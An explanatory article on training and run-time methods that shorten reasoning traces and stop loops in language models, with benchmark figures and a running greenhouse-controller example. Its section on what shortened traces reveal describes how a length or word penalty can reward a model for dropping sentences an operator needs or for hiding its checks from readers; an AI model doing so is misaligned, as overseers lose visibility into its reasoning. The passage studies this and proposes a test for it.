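The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the model's current correct answers to that problem. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.85. Length is judged relative to other correct answers to the same problem, so a typical 10,000-token answer to a hard problem gets the same reward as a typical 300-token answer to an easy one.

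Training can still make a model less accurate in exchange for shorter traces, even though every correct answer receives a reward above 0.8 and every wrong one receives 0. For example, short traces that are right 95% of the time and receive 0.95 when right average about 0.90, which is more than the 0.85 average for long traces that are always right and receive 0.85. Arora and Zanette's proof that their reward preserves accuracy applies only to an idealized setting in which the model can learn to always answer every problem correctly.

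The researchers trained R1-Distill-7B on 3,200 math problems for 100 steps, which took about 20 hours. On MATH-500, a length penalty of α = 0.1 cut the average response from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, or 30%, and accuracy fell by 1%. On AIME 2024, α = 0.2 cut it from 14,000 to 9,000, or 36%, and accuracy fell by 2%. Training with no penalty also shortened responses on both benchmarks, so the penalty accounts for only part of these reductions. Compared with training without a penalty, α = 0.2 shortened responses by 77% on GSM8K, where the problems are easier, and by 22% on AIME.

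Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, also from 2025, uses the shortest and longest attempts in the group as its reference points:

bonus = 0.5 − (tokens − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

A right answer gets the bonus whether it is positive or negative, but a wrong answer gets it only if it is negative, so a short wrong answer gains nothing. Three correct greenhouse traces of 250, 750 and 1,250 tokens get bonuses of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Correct traces of 250, 255 and 260 tokens would get the same bonuses, so a difference of 10 tokens can change the bonus as much as a difference of 1,000.

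Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of penalty on three Qwen3 models in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. The penalty reduced reasoning tokens by 2% to 6% but lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Two of the three models produced longer traces than they did after the same training without a penalty. Wei and colleagues used the penalty as a baseline for their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully.

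GRPO, described earlier, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When all the attempts at a problem are right, their scores differ only in the length term, and the division rescales those differences to a standard size. Arora and Zanette show that if the scores are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer's advantage is √3, or about 1.7, whatever α is. Even a small length penalty therefore has a strong effect on easy problems. When Arora and Zanette included the division, responses shrank quickly and accuracy fell sharply, so they left it out.

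Other variants change which answers the penalty affects. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several. One of them, ALP, applies a stronger penalty to problems the model gets right more often, so hard problems can keep their long traces. DRPO gives more weight to shorter correct answers but never discourages a correct answer for being long.

### A target length in the prompt

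Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They add "Think for N tokens" to each prompt, with N between 100 and 4,000 during training. Their first version, L1-Exact, uses this reward:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target − tokens|

L1-Exact's reward falls by 0.3 when a response misses its target length by 1,000 tokens, even if the response is too short. A greenhouse controller with a target of 1,250 tokens would lose 0.3 for giving the right command after one 250-token pass over the sensor readings. It could easily reach the target by going over the readings four more times, so this reward could teach re-analysis. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that L1-Exact may use extra tokens on simple problems.

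Their second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum:

reward = correctness × clip(α × (target − tokens) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. At α = 0.0003, a right answer earns 0.5 if its length is exactly on target, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under, and nothing once it is about 1,700 tokens over. A model would now earn more for reaching the right answer in a single pass over the input than in five passes.

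L1-Exact and L1-Max both start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, they scored 20 to 25 points higher than the base model did with a limit imposed at run time. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than the base model trained under a 4,000-token cap with no length target, and most of the loss was on AIME. L1-Max matched the capped model, sometimes with half the tokens of L1-Exact. On four math benchmarks, L1-Max averaged 47.8% with 816 tokens, compared with 45.6% for GPT-4o with 840.

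On math problems, the average length was within about 3% of the target. It missed by 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge, which were not part of the training. Averages hide the errors in single responses, because long and short responses cancel out. The root-mean-square error for single responses was 18% on math, and longer training reduced it to 10%. This error matters more than the average to a controller with a deadline. At a ten-second interval, the greenhouse controller has a ceiling of 920 tokens, so the operator would have to set a target of about 680 to leave room for an error of twice 18%.

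The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the use of the method in a much larger project. The developers trained their model for about 300 steps with the exact reward and 100 with the maximum, using targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### A hard cut-off

Training can also give no reward to any attempt that reaches a fixed token limit. Length below the limit is not penalized, so a cap of 4,096 tokens would not discourage the greenhouse controller's five passes. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tests caps of 16,000 and 8,000 tokens, and a softer version in which the penalty starts earlier and grows gradually. Responses to the training problems averaged 8,000 tokens, so the lower cap cuts off many attempts at first. If it cuts off most attempts at a hard problem, the model can learn little from that problem.

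Simply capping a model's output length during training can be competitive with rewarding it for meeting an explicit length target. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model with a cap of 4,000 tokens, down from 24,000 in its earlier training. L1, which they trained with a length target, was no more accurate, but it lets users change the length after training.

### Charging for repetition instead of length

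All of these rewards treat a necessary step and a fifth pass over the sensors alike. Zhen and colleagues divide the response at the first sentence that contains the correct answer, and penalize what comes before and after it in different ways:

reward = correctness × p_int × p_ext

The factor p_ext is the share of the response up to and including that sentence. If the greenhouse controller gives the right command at the end of its first pass and then makes four more passes, p_ext is 250 ÷ 1,250 = 0.2, and the reward falls by 80%.

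The factor p_int covers the text before the answer, using the internal redundancy degree described earlier, which is the average similarity s between neighboring windows of text:

p_int = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.7)))

The factor works like a soft threshold, falling from 0.98 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.5 at 0.7 and 0.02 at 0.9. Zhen and colleagues chose this shape because a penalty that rose steadily could push the model to skip steps.

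Across GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, responses became 41.3% shorter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40.1% shorter for a 7-billion-parameter model, with competitive accuracy. Responses also became shorter on science questions and programming tasks, which the researchers used only to test transfer. The penalty on text after the answer could remove most of that text with little loss of accuracy, but the penalty on text before the answer soon reduced accuracy.

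Neither factor measures repetition exactly. The first check of an answer lowers p_ext as much as the fifth does, and p_int shares the weaknesses of other similarity measures.

### Editing the model's attempts

Wei and colleagues avoid lowering the score of the steps that led to the answer. They first observed ordinary training, rewarding Qwen3-4B-Base only for correct and properly formatted answers. As its accuracy rose, the model used words associated with checking more often, both before and after the first correct answer. Among attempts at the same problem, successful ones also repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful ones.

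GRPO makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, so it reinforces those repeats together with the solution. This explains why repetition might grow during training, whereas the argument that rewards ignore length explains only why it survives. However, the difference between successful and unsuccessful attempts was small at the start, and an unsuccessful attempt may repeat its final answer less because it reached that answer late.

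Their method, dynamic rollout editing, gives the model a shorter version of its own attempt to learn from:

1. Software finds the first sentence by which the trace contains the right answer.
2. From there on, it tries adding the words "Final Answer" after each sentence. It cuts the trace at the first place where the model then gives the right answer and closes its reasoning.
3. The model writes its reply again from the shortened trace. The software keeps the edit only if the reply is right.
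4. An accepted edit scores 1, a right answer without an edit scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1.

The original and the edited attempt share an opening. Because the original now has the lower score, training would discourage that opening too, so the researchers exclude it from the original's part of the update. They also change GRPO's usual limit on updates because it could stop the model from learning an ending it was unlikely to write.

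This table shows how each kind of training changed reasoning tokens and accuracy, averaged over GPQA, a programming benchmark and three years of AIME problems. S-GRPO cuts one reasoning trace at several points and rewards correct answers more when the cut is earlier.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | −4% tokens, −0.3 points | −2%, −0.5 | −9%, −2.1 |
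| GRPO with Kimi's penalty | −2%, −1.4 | −4%, −1.0 | −6%, −1.6 |
| S-GRPO | +4%, −0.4 | +9%, −1.4 | +9%, −1.9 |
| Rollout editing | −28%, +0.4 | −22%, +0.2 | −25%, −1.0 |

Editing shortened the reasoning mostly after the first right answer, and the model restated its answer less often. Kimi's length penalty hardly changed the number of restatements. This is one of the few direct measurements of repetition in research on length penalties, and it suggests that a general preference for short attempts doesn't necessarily remove repetition.

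The S-GRPO results contradict Yue and colleagues' survey, which describes the method as improving both efficiency and accuracy. The Qwen3 models had already been trained extensively, so any method may have less room to improve them.

Editing also works less broadly than the averages suggest. The training problems were all mathematical, and on programming tasks the saving was only 8% to 17%. The software also needs the right answer to locate the cut. The greenhouse operator could calculate that answer from the fan rule, but for many controllers there is no answer key.

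### Fine-tuning on short traces

A model can also learn brevity by imitation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, have a model write three traces for each training problem. They discard those that loop or end in a wrong answer and keep the shortest of the rest. They then remove the longest of these across the whole training set, using a limit that a few enormous traces can't distort:

limit = median length + α × median distance from the median

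Suppose the remaining traces have 200, 250, 300, 400 and 2,000 tokens. The median is 300, the distances from it are 100, 50, 0, 100 and 1,700, and the median distance is 100. With α = 1, the limit is 300 + 100 = 400 tokens, so only the 2,000-token trace is removed. The model then trains on the traces that are left.

Huang and colleagues wanted to prevent loops in particular. In their tests of reasoning models on programming problems, the strict 30-gram rule found loops in 86% of the runs that reached a limit of about 16,000 tokens. These are the results of their method for R1-Distill-7B, before and after training:

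| Task | Average tokens | Accuracy | Runs with loops | Truncated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for math problems (MathQA-Python) | 1,456 → 877 | 63.7% → 74.9% | 4.5% → 1.2% | 5.8% → 1.6% |
| Finding defects in code | 1,836 → 785 | 44.7% → 50.5% | 8.1% → 0.3% | 8.6% → 0.3% |
| Matching code to a search query | 472 → 341 | 72.4% → 77.3% | 0.16% → 0.01% | 0.19% → 0.01% |
| General programming problems (APPS) | 10,953 → 9,451 | 30.8% → 37.5% | 55.1% → 34.2% | 56.5% → 38.1% |

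Selecting for shorter traces contributed little to the gain in accuracy on most of these tasks. Fine-tuning on the model's own traces without selecting for length raised accuracy to 74.6% on MathQA-Python and 36.6% on APPS, almost as high as the full method, though the traces on MathQA-Python were considerably longer, averaging 1,177 tokens. Selection improved accuracy on the code-search task, where fine-tuning without it reached only 72.5%.

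On APPS, the saving seems to come entirely from fewer truncated runs. If each truncated run used 16,384 tokens, finished runs averaged about 3,900 tokens before training and 5,200 after. This average probably rose because the trained model finished some hard problems on which it used to loop. The extra finished runs make the result better for a controller than a 14% saving alone would be, because a finished run can return a command.

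However, a third of the APPS runs still looped. Assuming every looping run was truncated, the number of truncated runs without a detected loop rose from 71 to 194 out of 5,000. Some of these runs may contain repetition that the strict rule misses.

Arora and Zanette had less success with a similar method. They fine-tuned their models on the shortest correct answer out of eight, and this appeared to work less well than cutting the original model off at run time. They trained on mathematics, which R1-Distill-7B already did well, whereas Huang and colleagues trained on programming tasks, where the model had more to learn.

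Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think How to Think*, put explicit cues into the training traces. They pair easy problems with short solutions that begin with a statement that the question is simple, and hard problems with long solutions. They use GPT-4 to find an unnecessary check in some of the long traces, then replace everything from there on with "Everything seems ok, let's move on." To teach the model to escape from loops, they copy a passage several times and follow it with a sentence about being stuck and needing to break out.

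For R1-Distill-7B, this shortened the average response by 74% on GSM8K, 38% on MATH-500 and 29% on AIME 2024, without reducing accuracy. On MATH, the number of passages with words like "Wait" fell from 27 to 12 per response. The share of wrong answers that ended in a loop fell from 59.5% to 21.4%.

### Hard problems and useful checks

Stronger pressure to be brief eventually reduces accuracy. Arora and Zanette's models lost more accuracy at α = 0.4 than at lower settings, apparently because responses shrank faster than the models could adapt. When Huang and colleagues made their length filter stricter, the saving on MathQA-Python rose from 26% to 43%, but accuracy fell from 74.4% to 72.8%.

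Accuracy also depends on how the traces are shortened. TokenSkip trains a model on traces from which software has deleted the less important words. When Huang and colleagues applied it to R1-Distill-7B, accuracy fell from 63.7% to under 2% on MathQA-Python and from 30.8% to zero on APPS, because the model produced programs that would not run.

Training can lower accuracy on hard problems even without a length penalty. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Kimi's penalty, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 68.8% to 66.0%, but the same training without the penalty lowered it to 64.8%. Researchers who compare a penalized model only with the original can therefore mistake a loss caused by the training data or algorithm for an effect of the penalty.

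Penalties can also discourage worthwhile checks. Suppose a model reaches an answer in 200 tokens and is right 90% of the time, and a 100-token check would correct every error. At λ = 0.0001, the basic penalty subtracts 0.01 for a check that raises accuracy by 10 points, so the check still increases the expected reward.

Under Zhen and colleagues' p_ext, the same check lowers the average reward. In the nine cases out of ten where the first answer is right, the check lowers the reward to 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67. In the tenth, the right answer appears only after the check, so the reward is 1. The average is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70, compared with 0.90 for a model that never checks. The check would raise the average reward only if the first answer were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

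The small losses in Zhen and colleagues' results suggest that this didn't matter much on their math problems. It could matter more for a controller, where preventing one wrong command may justify many checks. An operator could account for this by setting the penalty for a wrong command above 1, or by leaving the first check out of the token count.

### Whether shorter traces keep right answers

Caldarella and colleagues conclude that brevity doesn't reliably reduce harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches a right answer and then abandons it. This is despite a shorter trace offering fewer chances to abandon a right answer. Their main evidence is that stopping early at run time raised the rate of harmful overthinking. They also compare VL-Rethinker, which was trained to reflect on its answers, with DualMind-VLM, which was trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning.

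DualMind-VLM wrote an average of 11.2 steps, compared with 23.4 for VL-Rethinker, and was almost equally accurate. DualMind-VLM's harmful rate was 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. On four of the six benchmarks, covering diagrams, visual mathematics and general questions about images, its rate was a little over half of VL-Rethinker's. This comparison gives some support to the view that training for brevity helps.

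The support is weak because the models differ in more than trace length. A shorter trace also gives the model fewer chances to name the right answer by luck, which by itself lowers the harmful rate.

Rollout editing targets the problem more directly. If an attempt finds the right answer and then abandons it, the edited version ends before that happens and gets the top score, while the original gets the lowest. Wei and colleagues don't report how often their trained models still abandoned a right answer. Accuracy changed by a point or less, so any improvement was either small or offset by losses elsewhere.

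### What a shortened trace reveals

People who run or study a model may read its trace to find out why it acted as it did. None of these studies measured whether a length penalty makes that easier or harder. Zhen and colleagues suggest that concise traces are easier to interpret, and Huang and colleagues argue that their method keeps the reasoning transparent because it leaves the steps in words. Neither team tested its claim with readers or monitoring software.

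Training a model to reason more briefly could make its output more or less useful to a reader. Removing four identical passes over the sensors makes the fifth easier to find. But a length penalty also applies to text that matters to a reader and does not affect the score. If the greenhouse controller writes "Sensor 5 looks faulty, so I left it out", the sentence adds tokens, and the command may be the same without it. In that case, the reward is higher without the sentence, even though it is the part the operator most needs to see.

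Shorter traces can differ from longer ones in content as well as length. In Aggarwal and Welleck's models, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent, relative to length, in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones. These counts don't show whether the models checked less in the shorter outputs or only wrote less about checking.

A length penalty can also change how text is divided between the reasoning trace and the answer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without a penalty, answers grew quickly during training while traces stayed about the same length. With the penalty, traces and answers grew together, and the answers ended up shorter than without it. Anyone who compares only the traces of two models could mistake such a shift for a change in how much the models reason.

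The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty meant to stop the model from thinking aloud in a mode intended for direct answers. The developers reduced the reward for correct answers that contained words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, math responses contained an average of 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without any measures to make responses concise. The developers did not apply the penalty to math and reasoning tasks in the model's reasoning mode. A model could avoid the penalty there by checking its work without using the listed words, which would make the checks harder to find and save few tokens.

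Researchers could test directly whether a length penalty makes traces less revealing by training the same model with and without the penalty, adding to the prompt a hint that changes the model's answer, and counting how often each version's trace mentions the hint.

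## Limits, early stopping and prompts at run time

An operator who rents a model from a provider usually can't retrain it, but other controls act on each call as it runs, without changing the model's weights. These controls differ in the access they need and in what they guarantee.

| Control | Access it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or stated budget | the prompt | nothing |
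| Effort setting | a parameter in the provider's interface | nothing about length |
| Output budget | a parameter in the provider's interface | a maximum length, but no answer |
| Forced transition | a way to insert a marker during generation | an end to the trace, with tokens left for the answer |
| Early exit | the trace as it appears, trial answers and usually token probabilities | an exit only if the signal appears |
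| Loop detection from internal states | the model's internal activity | an exit only if the signal appears |

### Prompts and stated budgets

In their programming study, Twist and colleagues tried adding each of four instructions to every task. One asked the model to keep its reasoning brief and make sure to answer. Another set a limit of 8,000 reasoning tokens. A third discouraged step-by-step reasoning and asked for a short look at inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices. The last asked for a plan first and set no limit on length.

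The third instruction cut Qwen3-8B's average overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6%, with similar accuracy. But the same instruction and the one asking for brevity lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points on Qwen3-32B, which rarely overflowed and so had little room to improve. The instructions helped least with the models that overflowed most. Even with the best instruction for each, Llama-R1-8B still overflowed on more than 34% of tasks and CodeReason-7B on more than 45%. All four instructions made OpenReason-7B overflow more often.

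An instruction in every prompt also affects the calls that were going well. HOAi avoided this by sending its message only after an overflow.

The stated limit of 8,000 tokens largely preserved Qwen3-32B's accuracy, but it had little effect on the length of most models' output. Only OLMo3-7B changed much, with the share of its runs that went past 8,000 tokens falling from 36% to 22%. Aggarwal and Welleck's models came much closer to their target lengths, but Aggarwal and Welleck had trained them to follow those targets.

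The same instruction can greatly reduce accuracy on one task but not on another. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* tested a prompt that sets a word budget for the whole response. With this prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking used 46% fewer tokens on GPQA and still answered 72.7% of the questions correctly. On AIME 2025, it used 60% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 20.0%.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives a sample instruction to think only when this will meaningfully improve the answer, and to respond directly when in doubt. It warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording, and recommends lowering the effort setting first.

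None of these instructions specifically targets repetition. A greenhouse operator could ask the model to go over the ten readings only once, but would have to test whether it does.

### Effort settings and hard limits

Providers offer an effort setting that influences how much a model reasons. OpenAI's values run from "none" to "max", but each model supports only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject "none". Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels from "low" to "max". Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to "high", and its thinking is always on.

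Anthropic calls the effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". An older Claude setting gave thinking its own token budget, but according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Sonnet 5 rejects requests that use it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a test feature that shows some Claude models a running count of the tokens they have left for a whole task.

| Setting | What it covers | Hard limit? |
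|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning effort | the reasoning | no |
| Anthropic's effort | thinking, tool calls and text | no |
| Anthropic's task budget | thinking, tool calls, their results and output across a task | no |
| Maximum output tokens, at both | reasoning and answer in one call | yes |

The only hard limit in the table is the output budget, which reserves no tokens for the answer. At a ten-second interval, the greenhouse controller has time to generate 980 tokens. Capping its output there would end every call on time, but a call still reasoning at that point would return no command.

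When calls reach the cap, Anthropic recommends raising it if the answers needed the reasoning and lowering the effort if the model was overthinking. Its usage record counts thinking tokens separately, so an operator can tell whether the reasoning used up the cap or the answer was cut short, even without seeing the trace.

Higher effort can cause overthinking. OpenAI warns of this for tasks with conflicting instructions or weak stopping criteria. Anthropic gives a similar warning about "max" effort on Claude Opus 4.7 for some tasks that require structured output, which most controllers produce. More effort didn't help GPT-OSS 20B in the load-balancer study.

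At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check or stop early in long agent prompts. Effort levels also aren't comparable across models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 use different amounts of thinking at the same level, so an operator who upgrades has to test the setting again.

Several Claude models, including Fable 5.2, accept a new effort level mid-conversation without losing the cached prompt. A controller could therefore run at low effort and switch to a higher level when a sensor reading looks wrong.

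### Penalties on repeated tokens

Some interfaces let the developer make tokens less likely once they have appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score after its first appearance, while a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token appears. A repetition penalty scales the score down instead. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, tested all three on R1-Distill-7B at temperature 0.6:

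| Penalty | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 90.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Repetition | 86.1% | 87.2% | 25.8% | 49.5% |
| Presence | 89.6% | 89.8% | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| Frequency | 78.5% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 36.9% |

The frequency penalty lowered accuracy by far the most, probably because a long calculation has to use the same digits and symbols many times. Xie and colleagues consider all three penalties too unpredictable to use. That seems too harsh a judgment of the presence penalty, which raised accuracy on two benchmarks and lowered it by at most a point on the others. But the comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the presence penalty reduced repetition.

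A higher temperature also makes loops rarer, but *Circular Reasoning* found that numerical loops persisted even at temperature 1.

### Forced transitions

A forced transition gives the trace a limit of its own. Twist and colleagues used this procedure:

1. The model reasons normally until it finishes or reaches the limit.
2. If it is still reasoning at the limit, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker.
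3. The model continues in the answer, using whatever is left of the 32,000-token output budget.

The study tested reasoning limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. CodeReason-7B's accuracy was almost 20 percentage points higher with its best limit than with no limit. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also improved, and the larger Qwen3 models matched or slightly exceeded their usual accuracy. OpenReason-7B did best with a limit of 0, which means no reasoning phase. Since most overflows in this study were loops, the gains suggest that a model can often still give a correct answer after the software interrupts a loop.

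Llama-R1-8B's tokens per correct answer fell from about 300,000 to 61,000, but its average output only halved, from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900. Much of the drop that shorter outputs don't explain probably comes from a few more correct answers on the hardest benchmarks, where tokens per correct answer are highest.

These figures are upper bounds because Twist and colleagues chose the best limit for each model after seeing its results on the same tasks. An operator has to choose a limit based on past calls and apply it to new ones. The best limit also depended on the task. On hard programming problems, several models kept improving as the limit rose, while on the short-answer tasks the Qwen3 models gained little after the first few thousand tokens. A controller does the same kind of task on every call, which should make the choice easier.

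If 5% of the greenhouse controller's calls loop, a forced transition after 920 reasoning tokens would bring the average to 0.95 × 310 + 0.05 × 980, or about 344 tokens per call. Every call would return a command on time, provided the model writes the command immediately after the marker. A plain output limit of 1,000 tokens would lose 50 commands in every 1,000 calls. Koh and colleagues found that models sometimes continue reasoning in the answer, and here the model would have only 60 tokens left. The command could also be wrong if the model had not worked it out before the loop began.

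### Stopping when steps repeat and the answer is stable

A fixed limit can cut off a model that is still making progress, and a model that finishes early can keep repeating itself until it reaches the limit. Early exit is meant to avoid both problems by checking the trace for signs that the model has finished. PUMA, the method in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, stops the model only when its latest steps add nothing new and its answer is stable.

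1. A small embedding model compares each step with the one before it. If their similarity exceeds 0.35, the software flags the step as redundant.
2. At a flagged step, the software asks the model for a trial answer and calculates its confidence, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens.
3. If this confidence exceeds 0.98, the software waits for the next flagged step and asks again. It ends the trace if the answer is the same and the confidence has fallen by no more than 0.03.
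4. After 50 steps, a fallback called the loop breaker can also end the trace. It requires several redundant steps in a row and at least one trial answer so far with a confidence above 0.8.

The threshold of 0.35 is much lower than those Li and colleagues used because Min and colleagues trained their embedding model to give low similarity scores to steps that make progress, even when the steps are about the same thing.

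In the greenhouse trace, the detector might flag line 4 because it restates the mean, and the trial answer would be 60%. If the detector also flagged line 5 and the trial answer stayed the same, the trace would end there, before line 6 and the loop. PUMA therefore can't stop a trace until some repetition has occurred. Like other methods that compare only neighboring steps, it also misses steps that repeat much earlier ones.

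Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA generated 26.2% fewer tokens, including those spent on trial answers. This table gives average accuracy and token savings for three of the models:

| Method | R1-Distill-7B | Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Stop when trial answers agree | 35.1%, saves 82% | 21.9%, saves 84% | 23.2%, saves 91% |
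| Stop at a confident trial answer (DEER) | 57.9%, saves 22% | 61.2%, uses 31% more | 81.3%, saves 22% |
| PUMA | 60.2%, saves 36% | 64.7%, saves 20% | 82.5%, saves 28% |

DEER can use more tokens than it saves because it prompts the model for so many trial answers. With DEER, Nemotron-Nano-8B used about four times as many tokens on GPQA as the full trace.

PUMA's small gains in average accuracy are less well supported than its savings. The averages weight each benchmark equally, and two of the five are AIME sets with only 30 problems each. On the much larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, all three models lost 0.2 to 2.7 points.

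Min and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the redundancy detector, the software prompted R1-Distill-7B for a trial answer at every step, and accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Without the confidence requirement, accuracy fell by 6.5 points. Without the loop breaker, the saving fell from 35.6% to 22.6%. In the three models above, most runs that the loop breaker stopped would have ended without a correct answer anyway. The answer from such a run is probably a poor basis for action, so a controller might do better to treat these exits as failures and use a fixed rule. Stopping early would still leave more time to apply that rule.

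PUMA made R1-Distill-7B 1.4 times as fast and R1-Distill-14B 1.28 times as fast. The trial answers took 0.2 to 0.57 seconds per question, which is short compared with the time needed to generate a long mathematics trace, but not compared with the greenhouse controller's 2.5-second pass.

### Cutting a loop and restarting

Word Salad Chopper deals only with repetition. To train its detector, Xie and colleagues split 1,000 traces from each model into chunks at blank lines. They labeled a chunk as repetitive if its similarity to one of the previous 100 chunks was at least 0.99, then found the first run of several repetitive chunks and labeled everything from there on as looping. The detector is a linear classifier that predicts the looping label from the model's internal state at the blank line that ends each chunk.

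At run time, the software applies the classifier at every blank line. After two looping chunks in a row, it cuts the trace at that point, adds a prompt to continue, and gives the model a fixed number of tokens to finish. The classifier takes almost no time because it only computes a weighted sum for each chunk. These are the results for R1-Distill-7B:

| Benchmark | Temperature | Accuracy | Average tokens |
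|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0 | 87.6% → 86.8% | 4,925 → 3,399 |
| GPQA | 0 | 45.0% → 42.4% | 12,974 → 6,027 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 90.8% → 90.4% | 3,597 → 3,215 |
| GPQA | 0.6 | 43.4% → 43.4% | 6,201 → 5,345 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.6 | 37.9% → 36.3% | 15,305 → 12,239 |

The savings are much larger at temperature 0, where loops are more common. On GPQA, raising the temperature to 0.6 shortened the output about as much as the chopper did at temperature 0. An operator who doesn't need identical outputs for identical inputs could therefore try a higher temperature first.

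Xie and colleagues say that a model is unlikely to leave a loop by itself. Their figures support this at temperature 0, where 82% to 98% of R1-Distill-7B's chunks after the cutting point were repetitive. At temperature 0.6, only 14% were repetitive on AIME 2025 and 22% on MATH-500, so in many of these traces the model evidently went on to write something new.

The restart makes up for cuts that come too soon. On GSM8K at temperature 0.6, cutting without a restart lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 78.2%, and adding the restart brought it back to 89.7%. Cutting a run that would loop until its budget is gone doesn't lower accuracy, because that run can't give a correct answer. At least 11 in every 100 runs must therefore have been on course for a correct answer when the software cut them.

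Some runs loop again after the restart, but the fixed allowance limits how long they can continue. Each model needs a separately trained classifier, and the classifier's accuracy varied with the task. For R1-Distill-7B, accuracy was above 88% in most tests but only 78% on AIME 2025 at temperature 0.6.

### False alarms and the word "wait"

An alarm that goes off before a loop starts could save more, but it is also wrong more often. The detector in *Circular Reasoning* gives every sentence a score x for how much the model's internal state resembles a loop, and keeps a running total:

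total = max(0, previous total + x − r)

Here r is the average score in normal traces. A single odd sentence has little effect, because the total falls again when the scores return to normal. The detector raises an alarm only if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Without this last requirement, it raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal traces.

Even with the requirement, false alarms are a problem when loops are rare. For R1-Distill-7B, the detector caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms in 24% of normal traces. If 5% of the greenhouse controller's calls looped, 1,000 calls would produce 37 correct alarms and 228 false ones, so about six in seven alarms would be false. Such an alarm could justify a trial answer, which takes a few tokens, but not cutting off the trace immediately.

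Stopping the model when it writes "Wait" or "But" may be simpler, but it can also cut off useful reasoning. These words become more frequent just before a loop, but they also appear in traces that never loop. In the greenhouse trace, "Wait, is 26.3 really above 26.0?" introduces a redundant check, while "Wait, sensor 5 looks faulty" introduces a new calculation that could change the command. A rule that stops at "Wait" would remove both, because whether the model has good reason to reconsider depends on what follows the word.

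*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses such words deliberately. A second model is trained to read each step and the remaining budget, decide whether the reasoning model should, for example, explore, check or conclude, and write the first words of the next step, such as "Wait, let me verify". This method cut R1-Distill-7B's tokens by 37% on AIME 2024 and raised accuracy from 51.3% to 60.0%. On MATH-500, it cut tokens by 57% but lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 85.2%.

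The two models can serve many requests at once with little loss of total throughput. A single call may still be slow because the models take turns at every step, and a controller's deadline applies to each call.

Xia and colleagues also tested DEER, but their results were very different from those of Min and colleagues. With DEER, R1-Distill-7B scored 77.8% on MATH-500 in one study and 90.6% in the other. Results for early-exit methods evidently depend a lot on how researchers set them up, so an operator should test a method on their own calls before relying on published figures.

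### Spending a shared budget across decisions

The controls described so far treat each call separately. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that takes many steps and has one reasoning budget for all of them. In two of the paper's five benchmarks, the agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 steps and can allot either 128 or 1,024 to each. Always choosing the larger allowance would use up the budget after eight steps.

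A small predictor chooses the allowance, while the language model itself stays unchanged. To train the predictor, Yan and colleagues save the state of a task partway through and finish the task twice from there, once with the short allowance for the next step and once with the long one. They record two differences:

quality gain = final quality with long − final quality with short

processing saved = (total processing with short − total processing with long) ÷ the larger of the two

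The second can be positive even though the long allowance uses more tokens at first, because better reasoning at one step can prevent mistakes that the agent would have to repair later. The predictor learns to estimate both differences from what the agent has seen so far. At run time, it calculates

score = quality gain + 0.05 × processing saved − p₁ × O − p₂ × H

and chooses the long allowance if the score is at least zero. O is the extra 896 tokens as a share of the remaining budget, multiplied by the share of steps still to come after this one. H measures how far a long allowance now would leave the agent short of the 128 tokens it needs for each later step, as a share of the total budget. The prices p₁ and p₂ are learned in training.

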